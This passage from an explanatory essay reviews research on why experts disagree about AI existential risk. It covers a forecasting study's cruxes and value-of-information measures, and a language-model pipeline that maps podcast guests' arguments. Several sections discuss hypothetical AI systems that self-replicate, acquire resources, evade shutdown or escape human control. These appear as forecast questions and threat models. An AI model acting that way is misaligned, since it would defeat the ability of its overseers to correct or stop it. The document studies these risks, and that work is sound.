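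*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes this method, called adversarial collaboration, as opposing scientists designing a decisive test together. Often a neutral umpire makes each side show that it can state the other's view fairly, and both sides agree in advance which results would change their views. Outright conversions are rare. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Those scholars could run experiments, but nobody can run one on the year 2100, so the institute had its participants look for events before 2030 that would be evidence about the rest of the century.

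The institute had already tried once to get the two camps to persuade each other. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, 169 forecasters went through four stages of discussion from June to October 2022. Eighty were superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 were experts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

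Critics had explanations for this. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had seen little of the arguments about extinction before. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another wrote that discussion within the teams had declined. The 2023 study was partly a response to these complaints.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues picked nine superforecasters and two domain experts for the skeptical group. All eleven had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first members of the concerned group, and a wider search added AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The team expected members of this group to put the risk above 10%. The labels don't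 fit every member well, since the least worried person in the concerned group began at 4% and the most worried skeptic at 3%.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning at least a million years with either annual world economic output below $1 trillion or a population below one million. An AI takeover that left a large human population alive and reasonably productive didn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because such a takeover had come to seem more likely, which would not reassure anyone who considers a permanent loss of control a catastrophe in itself.

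Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with outside specialists. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts of about an hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

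By the end, the skeptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited the political and public response to AI risk, which was growing quickly that spring after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly because the public mood had shifted. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed theirs to correct a typo. One skeptic doubled their forecast simply because most people's forecasts were higher.

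Rosenberg and colleagues consider four possible reasons why the disagreement persisted. The two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or expect much the same until 2030 and different things afterwards. Or they might differ in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

The evidence on engagement comes mainly from a closing survey that asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. For the skeptical side, concerned participants listed much the same arguments as the skeptics did: extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics could report the concerned group's arguments that alignment is difficult, that progress is fast, and that developers have incentives to be careless.

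The lists did not match perfectly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had missed the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which is that *survival* also requires many things to go right. The concerned group's account of the skeptics also omits the objection that nobody has given good evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people. The researchers judged how well the lists matched themselves. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it had not. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in most of the report and "strong" in its conclusion, but "moderate" is more accurate.

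Even so, people who could state most of their opponents' case kept disagreeing by a factor of more than a hundred. A map could therefore teach a citizens' panel the arguments on both sides and leave its members as divided as before, so agreement is a poor test of whether the map has helped.

### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), the amount by which a person expects an answer to change their belief. Unlike the crux analysis on the 2026 map, VOI needs only one person and accounts for how likely each answer is.

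Their example concerns someone called Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. Call the catastrophe U. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Call this C. If C happens, her estimate of U will rise to 28%. These three numbers fix a fourth, her estimate if C does not happen:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7%.

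The next step is to measure how far each possible new belief is from the old one. Plain subtraction would treat a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as trivial, though the risk has doubled. Rosenberg and colleagues think a move like that often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they use a logarithmic measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an old belief p and a new belief q, it is

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

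with logarithms to base 10. D is zero when the belief stays the same and grows as the two beliefs move apart. It has a practical meaning as well. Forecasters can earn a score equal to the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened, and D is the average improvement in that score from using q instead of p, if q is right.

VOI is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is:

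| | C happens | C does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's probability | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Her new estimate of U | 28% | 15.7% |
| Divergence from 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0027 |
| Probability × divergence | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0045. That number means little by itself, so the team compares it with the most that Alice could learn from any question, which is the VOI of asking a perfect oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. She expects a "yes" with probability 0.2 and a "no" with probability 0.8, so the oracle's VOI is 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8) = 0.2173. Her question's VOI is 2.08% of this maximum (0.0045 ÷ 0.2173).

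A question whose answer would leave Alice at either 28% or 15.7% scores about 2% of the maximum, which is about as high as the concerned group's best questions scored for its median member. When the team instead took each person's own best question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. For a skeptic who starts at 1%, a question would score about 9.5% if it had a one in five chance of raising the estimate to 3.4% and otherwise lowered it to 0.4%.

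Skeptics can't consistently expect large changes in their estimates, however open-minded they are, because they start so low. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who says 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. Percent of maximum accounts for this limit, so it is better for comparing the two groups.

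The inputs are less precise than they look. Participants gave the first three numbers, and the team calculated the fourth as above, so any mistake in the first three carries over. The team dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because they were incoherent or implied a certainty that nobody could have meant. Coherent answers could be unstable too. The concerned group twice forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if a pair of escalating AI disasters happened before 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. After about ten minutes' thought, their median was 37%. After about an hour it was 17%, which is lower than most of them had started with, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

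### What each group wanted to know

The table shows the value of some of the questions to the median member of each group, as a percentage of the maximum. These questions all have a 2030 deadline.

| Event | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
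| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
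| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just conformity. If alignment researchers who are worried today halve their risk estimates by 2030, they have presumably seen something reassuring, and the concerned group expects it would be reassured by it too. A skeptic who already thinks these researchers reason badly has no reason to follow them if they change their minds. One skeptic said they "seem to think very differently to me". This is a problem for anyone planning a panel's hearings, because a witness who has changed sides may impress only the side that already trusted them.

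Rosenberg and colleagues also conclude that, apart from this interest in their peers, the two groups' top cruxes do not overlap at all, but that depends on the measure. They rank the questions by raw VOI, which puts the question about evaluators eighth for the skeptics. By percent of maximum, it comes second for the skeptics, and it is in the concerned group's top five on either ranking. The results are also noisy. A ten-minute version of nearly the same question scored only 0.05% with the skeptics. When the team repeatedly resampled eleven people from the existing participants, most of the skeptics' ranking turned out to be chance, though the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each rival in about three quarters of the samples. The top of the concerned group's ranking was steadier.

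Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group. Besides economic growth, they covered:

- AI systems writing published academic reviews and popular apps without human help;
- a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans in how many see AI as a top priority;
- a US rule requiring tests of AI systems before deployment;
- four peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI models develop instrumental goals, such as self-preservation;
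- agreement among experts in fields like neuroscience and anthropology that most sufficiently intelligent agents would develop such goals.

Newspapers often write about several of these subjects, and a panel could spend a morning on one of them without discussing what the two groups disagree about. But some of the questions may have failed because of their wording. For example, both groups regarded instrumental goals as important to the risk, but one concerned participant thought that four published demonstrations would be easy to produce, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one.

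Participants were mostly estimating how worried they would be in a world where an event had happened, rather than what the event would cause, so the score for mandatory testing doesn't show that testing is useless. A testing law might make AI safer, but its passage might also be a sign that something had gone badly wrong. These could cancel out in a forecast even if the law were well worth having. A panel choosing policies therefore needs to ask experts separately what each policy would do.

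VOI is also low for events that forecasters consider unlikely, even if those events would change their estimates a lot. If evaluators reported that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic sees only a 1% chance of such a report, so the expected change is small. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and list them separately. When they recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for the events, the median VOI of the evaluators' question rose by a factor of about 120. People drafting emergency rules would probably learn more from the red flags than from the main ranking, since emergency rules are meant for unlikely events.

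These are cruxes for superforecasters and for people who study AI or know the field well. No ordinary citizens took part, and a member of the public might care about a question that none of the 22 participants thought to ask.

### Questions that bring people together or push them apart

A question can matter a great deal to two people without its answer bringing them closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measured whether it would with value of discrimination (VOD), which is two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect to have once they know the answer. A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, and a negative VOD marks a divergent crux.

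The calculation again uses D, but measures the disagreement between beliefs a and b in both directions, as D(a, b) + D(b, a). The two people usually differ about how likely each answer is, so the team combines their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. For example, suppose one person is 99% sure that AGI is coming and the other gives it 1%. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, the geometric mean is even odds, and each answer gets a weight of 50%. Suppose also that the first person puts the chance of doom at 60% with or without AGI, while the second puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without. Their current disagreement is about 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it did not. The VOD is about 0.52, so learning the answer would remove 40% of their disagreement on average.

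No real question came close to that. The best was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a project with similar aims would find that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question, counting both versions of it, was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues call the two people in the middle-ranked pair Blake and Yael.

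| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined chance that evaluators find the abilities is 22%. With that weight, answering the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement on the logarithmic scale. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points of disagreement, although averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0.

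Blake's view would hardly change whether or not evaluators find the abilities by 2030. The gap between Blake and Yael would widen if evaluators find them, and would narrow only if 2030 arrives without such a finding and Yael becomes a little less worried.

By Yael's own numbers, the gap isn't expected to narrow. With her 31.5% probability for the finding, the weighted average of her two possible later estimates equals her present one, and Blake stays near 0.2%, so the expected gap remains 22.7 points. With Blake's 15% probability, it shrinks to about 20.9 points. The 5% reduction comes from using a probability midway between theirs. That is a fair compromise for ranking questions, but an organiser shouldn't promise a panel that this evidence will close 5% of the gap between two witnesses.

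The most divergent crux, which works in the same way, is whether at least three of the five alignment researchers will have halved their estimates by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they had and to 33.8% if they had not. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Riley puts the chance of this happening at 20% and Claire puts it at 1%, so when their forecasts are combined, the outcome that would make Riley more worried is much more likely. The expected gap between them therefore grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

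The medians hide sharper disagreements about the evaluators' question. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5% if evaluators found the three abilities, because Kim found the idea of an AI "virus" that nobody could hunt down frightening. Ume, from the concerned group, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that only a well-aligned system would openly demonstrate such abilities to its testers, since a dangerous one would hide them or use them. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a crux map that showed only "evaluators find dangerous abilities" would omit that this finding would frighten one forecaster and reassure the other.

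The wording can also be read in different ways. One reader, commenting on a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out that a frontier model depends on specialised hardware and server setups. On one interpretation of the shutdown condition, evading deactivation would take the work of a team of engineers and be much harder than meeting the other two conditions. Some skeptics, by contrast, suspected that safety organisations would be too ready to declare the conditions met. Blake and Yael might therefore have been forecasting rather different events.

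These results are evidence against the idea that different expectations for the next few years explain the dispute, but the study could test only questions that someone had proposed.

### Agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested a survey about the longer term, which found a surprising agreement between the two groups. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, slightly above the concerned group's median of 88%. So most of the skeptics doubted the risk even though they expected AI to become this capable.

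The survey also covered a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI (whether by intention, by accident or through human misuse), a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in average life satisfaction in the median country to below 4 out of 10. The median country for 2020 to 2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7. The concerned group's median chance that at least one of these outcomes would happen in the next thousand years was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, but the two groups spread this risk over time very differently.

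| Period in which one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, which is why the skeptics' column adds up to more than 100%. The agreement is real but limited, and it comes partly from the longer period and partly from counting disasters that people survive. The concerned group's median estimate that AI would *deliberately* wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was about 0.02%. Changing the threshold alone doesn't remove the dispute either. The median estimate that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

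Skeptics who expect powerful AI this century gave several reasons to think that the worst will take much longer. A "long tail" of important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software, and an AI without physical capabilities would find it hard to gain power over the physical world. Society may also hold back from using powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop it by 2100 and then not use it widely, against 4% for the concerned group. Forecasters also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never".

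Many skeptics considered their own numbers alarming. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response. A panel deciding what a government should do may find this more useful than the gap in the forecasts, because two witnesses could differ by a factor of 25 about the probability and still support the same law.

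The longest-range crux was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median chance was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. This question was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, far more than any of the 2030 questions. Yet if such growth occurred, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates.

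Vincent and Stella, both from the concerned group, show why. Vincent would put the risk at 60% if the boom happened and 13.9% if it did not, because an AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1% if the boom happened and 19.8% if not. Stella had noticed that the question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that economists and AI researchers, who often debate whether such a boom is coming, should spend more of that effort on what it would mean for the risk.

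### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

The last of the four explanations is that the groups disagree about more than AI. Skeptics usually started from the idea that the world changes slowly and that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong. People in the concerned group tended to say instead that survival requires a long series of things to go right. They also thought the past was a poor guide to something as new as AI, or pointed to different precedents, such as the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

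Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely alongside machines smarter than they are. Marc Andreessen's argument also depends on which claim counts as extraordinary, and a map should show this disagreement separately from the factual ones.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether "worldview" was the right word. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which could be special pleading rather than a general way of thinking. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while those who expect no break can point to the record.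 A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side much, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records.

That last objection has some force, but most of the evidence about those records comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. No one has shown an ability to forecast technology over 77 years. The study also covered only one topic, so it can't show whether the same people would divide the same way over, say, nuclear power. Rosenberg and colleagues present their remarks about worldviews as observations rather than test results, and suggest studying other debates next.

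### The first answer

Nearly all the questions have a deadline of 2030, but AI has already done what one of them described. That question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 autonomous agents had resolved a Millennium problem, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes break down. They took less than 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The result easily qualifies, because the question required only that prompts to an AI system yield the key pieces of a solution, though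 a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal decision.

In 2023, the median skeptic had given this event a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Both groups had also said that it would hardly change their risk estimates. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not, so the breakthrough would, if anything, slightly reassure them. The question was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic. By these estimates, the two groups should remain about as far apart as before, even though the event is one of the most impressive things AI has ever done.

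However, these were guesses made in ten minutes, and people don't always know what will change their minds. Concerned forecasters often said new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but several then lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians had begun to pay attention.

The study considered each event only on its own, but much else about AI had also changed by the time the proof arrived. A skeptic might not be alarmed by a mathematical proof, a sudden gain in efficiency or an AI that resists shutdown individually, but still be alarmed by all three together. The institute's Conditional Trees project comes closer to addressing this problem, because it uses experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would be a more direct check.

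## Maps extracted from recorded debate by language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes took eight weeks and 22 participants, but hundreds of people have already explained their views on AI in public. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses language models to find where guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast disagree about AI. Episodes of this interview show typically last two or three hours. The December 2025 version of the paper sorted premises into four types and covered debates about existential risk and jobs. The September 2026 revision uses five types and adds a debate about AI companionship.

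### Five types of premise

The models turn each guest's argument into a reasoning chain, which is a conclusion and the premises that lead to it. Each premise is one of five types.

| Type | What the premise claims | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a word or category covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |
| Factual | What is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible |
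| Forecast | What will happen, without saying why | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Automation produces wealth gaps |
| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or desirable | Real human interaction is preferable |

The 2025 version had no separate type for forecasts, which mattered a great deal in the debates about existential risk and jobs.

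Three operators connect the premises. Implication (=>) means that one premise leads to another. Combination (+) joins premises that support a claim only when taken together, like the three premises that formed a single reason in the small argument map. Evaluation (^) attaches a value judgement to a claim. For example, it can attach the judgement that inequality threatens social stability to the claim that automation causes inequality.

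Roman Yampolskiy, for example, told Fridman that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs for a hundred years or more. That supports his conclusion only with the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The models add such premises on the assumption that the speaker's reasoning is coherent. They mark them as implicit, as human mappers do with square brackets, and score how clearly the speaker implied them.

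### From transcript to root divergence

Koçak and colleagues call their system PEEL. At each step, two "worker" models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, do the same task separately. An "integrator" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then compares the two answers with the source material and makes the final decision.

The team started with 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The workers summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out what Fridman said, and then extracted reasoning chains from the summaries. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. The models sorted them by topic and labelled each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on that topic.

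Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Eight guests counted as optimists because they thought the danger to civilisation came from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own.

PEEL then paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic conclusion from a different person. The models processed each of the resulting 9,182 pairs in three steps.

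1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair isn't a disagreement. The models found 7,526 pairs, or 82%, to be in conflict.
2. Where do the two chains conflict? A divergence is a place where they make incompatible claims about the same thing. Two claims that something *might* happen don't count if both could be true.
3. Which divergences are roots? If settling one divergence would also dissolve another, the second is derivative. A root doesn't depend on any other divergence, and a pair can have several.

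The three debates differed at the first step. Only 37% of opposed pairs about jobs were in conflict, and only 26% of those about companionship. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions often made claims that could both be true.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are at opposite ends of the scale, appeared in separate episodes and so never answered each other. LeCun concluded that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can keep superintelligence under control in the long run. PEEL found seven divergences between their chains, three of which were root divergences.

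| Root question | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up? | Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems | Systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malevolent actors |
| Can good AI systems contain rogue ones? | Causal | Many groups will build AI, and people can use the good systems against the rogue ones | An existential failure leaves no second chance |
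| Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | An existential failure leaves no second chance |

The other four divergences follow from the first. One is about which analogy fits. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades by improving it, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to perpetual motion.

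A citizens' panel could put the three root questions to both men almost as they stand, which is a useful result from two long interviews. But the table may count one dispute twice. Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance appears in two of the three roots, and if LeCun accepted it, both disputes would probably disappear.

Koçak and colleagues add that the two men do not disagree about values, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is very likely true, but neither chain contains an evaluative premise, stated or implicit, so there were no values for the models to compare. The two conclusions also differ in standard. LeCun says the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety. Someone could accept that no guarantee is possible and still think the remaining risk worth taking for the benefits of AI. How much risk is acceptable is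 a question of values, and a panel member would have to ask it separately.

### What the disputes are about

Counting the types of divergence would be misleading without a baseline. Speakers who mostly state facts will often disagree about facts, even if facts are no more controversial than other types of premise. The baseline is therefore the share of each type among all the premises in the two chains.

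The LeCun and Yampolskiy chains contain 23 premises. Twelve are factual (52%), seven are causal (30%), three are forecasts (13%) and one is definitional (4%). If divergences fell on premises at random, about half would be factual and one in eight would be a forecast. Instead, the roots are split evenly among the three root types, so this pair disagrees more about forecasts and less about facts than its premises would suggest.

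PEEL makes this comparison for every pair with at least one divergence and averages the results. In the table, the first figure is each type's share of root divergences, and the figure in brackets is its baseline.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
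| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causal claims or forecasts. Guests cite many facts but seldom have root disagreements about them.

Forecasts play an even larger part in the debate about jobs, where the main question is whether new work will replace the old, as it has in the past. One exception is the disagreement between Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of the four roots of their disagreement are causal (whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will correct itself), and the other two are evaluative. Dalio thinks that a change that harms many people calls for an emergency plan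 even if it benefits the average person, while Altman sees no cause for concern.

In the companionship debate, values and definitions matter more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, reported that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such figures but preferred real human interaction, and measuring users' moods wouldn't settle that disagreement. However, this debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the excess of evaluative and definitional disputes could be due to chance.

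Koçak and colleagues think the type of a dispute suggests how to deal with it. Many disputes about forecasts will be settled with time, research can narrow causal disputes, and people have to negotiate or reframe disputes about values and definitions. This would be a sensible way for a panel with only a few weekends to sort questions. Members can't wait to see whether a forecast comes true, but they can discuss what the government should do in either case.

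### What the human checks tested

After some training, two doctoral students read 30 randomly chosen summaries, wrote out the reasoning chains themselves, and then reviewed the chains PEEL had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. In the second round, on output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. They found no invented content, and their remaining complaints were minor.

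This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a chain. But the models also wrote the summaries the students worked from, so the students would not have known if a summary had left out, for example, a guest's aside about what makes a human life worthwhile.

They also did not judge whether two conclusions conflict, where the chains diverge, what type a divergence is or whether it is a root. The percentages in the table depend on all of these later steps. For those steps, the paper reports how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, all three gave the same answer about whether two conclusions conflict for 86% of pairs. Both workers found the same divergence 74% of the time, and they agreed on its exact location 60% of the time. When they found the same one, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. But models can agree and all be wrong, especially if they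 learned from much the same text. A few hundred divergences classified by people who had not seen the models' answers would be a far better test.

### Whether values are the main divide

*Why They Disagree* claims that values are not the main source of disagreement in any of the three debates. One objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of what they said would miss them. Koçak and colleagues reply that PEEL also recovers implicit premises, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found, and that it did detect value disputes about companionship. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which participants had months to bring up their values, also found mostly non-moral disagreement.

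The first reply shows that the method can find unstated values, but it doesn't show how many the method misses. A premise is easier to recover when the argument clearly needs it. Dalio's chain needs the premise that harm to many people calls for an emergency response, and the models supplied it. LeCun's argument looks complete without any premise about acceptable risk, so such a premise would be harder to recover.

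The figures for existential risk are also less clear than they appear. Evaluative disputes make up 11.1% of root divergences, well below their baseline of 16.6%, but 16.1% of all divergences, which is almost exactly the baseline. This conclusion is therefore an exception to the paper's claim that its conclusions hold whether one counts roots or all divergences. Guests clash over values about as often as their premises would predict, but the models tend to classify those clashes as consequences of some other dispute. That classification rests on a language model's guess about what two people would still disagree about if they settled something else.

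PEEL's catalogue of causal arguments contains a good example of a value dispute. Four guests counted as optimists partly because they argued that machines can repair themselves, survive in space and carry on humanity's legacy even if biological humans die out. Two guests counted as pessimists because they argued that machines will outlast humans and the long-term future belongs to machines. The two forecasts are nearly the same, and whether the outcome is good depends on how much it matters that the survivors are human.

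Some disputes also fit none of the five types well. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, described a specific way an AI could escape human control. PEEL classified one root as factual and the other as causal, yet much of their dispute is about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about grounds for belief. That is a serious gap for a map of AI risk, because the skeptical and concerned forecasters also differed over standards of evidence.

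The guests are also an unusual group. Fridman invites well-known researchers, executives and writers, and those with technical jobs in industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues limit their claim to "expert and expert-adjacent speakers". They chose the podcast because the interviews are long, the host is always the same, and he asks guests about their values and definitions as well as their technical beliefs. This makes the podcast a good source for comparing experts, but the choice of speakers also frames the debate, and a panel of citizens may well disagree about things these guests take for granted.

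The number of divergences is a poor measure of their importance. Two people might have five causal disputes that hardly matter to them and one dispute about values on which neither would give way. A guest who offered several conclusions is also counted several times. The paper adjusts its margins of error for the same conclusion appearing in many pairs, but it treats different conclusions from one guest as independent.

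The root test is the closest thing in PEEL to a measure of importance, but nobody asked Fridman's guests what would change their minds, so the roots are only possible cruxes. An organiser could draft questions from them and then ask the witnesses which ones matter.

### AMTAIR and the extraction of probabilities

Unlike PEEL, the prototype AMTAIR attaches probabilities to premises. Meyer (2025) describes it in a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. AMTAIR is meant to automate the work that the MTAIR team did by hand. A language model reads a paper about AI risk, and the software turns the argument into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, where each box has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. From these probabilities, a computer can calculate how likely any outcome is,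 or how the risk would change if a policy changed one of them.

AMTAIR works in two stages, the first of which extracts only the structure. *AMTAIR*, the thesis's design chapter, turns a short passage about artificial general intelligence into a chain in which developing such systems leads to an intelligence explosion, which leads to power-seeking behaviour, which leads to existential risk. A person can correct this structure before the second stage, in which the software writes a question for every probability the network needs and the model looks for answers in the text.

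In the chapter's illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 65% if AI systems seek power, 0.1% if they do not, and 10% overall. These numbers fix another one, the chance that the systems seek power:

(0.10 − 0.001) ÷ (0.65 − 0.001) = 0.153, or about 15%.

A reader who thinks power-seeking is much more likely than that must reject at least one of the three figures.

A network needs many more numbers than most writers give. A box with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. If the text has only words such as "likely", the model has to translate them into numbers. If the text gives no indication at all, the design assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no question with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but 50% is a strong claim about a step towards human extinction, and the writer may never have believed it.

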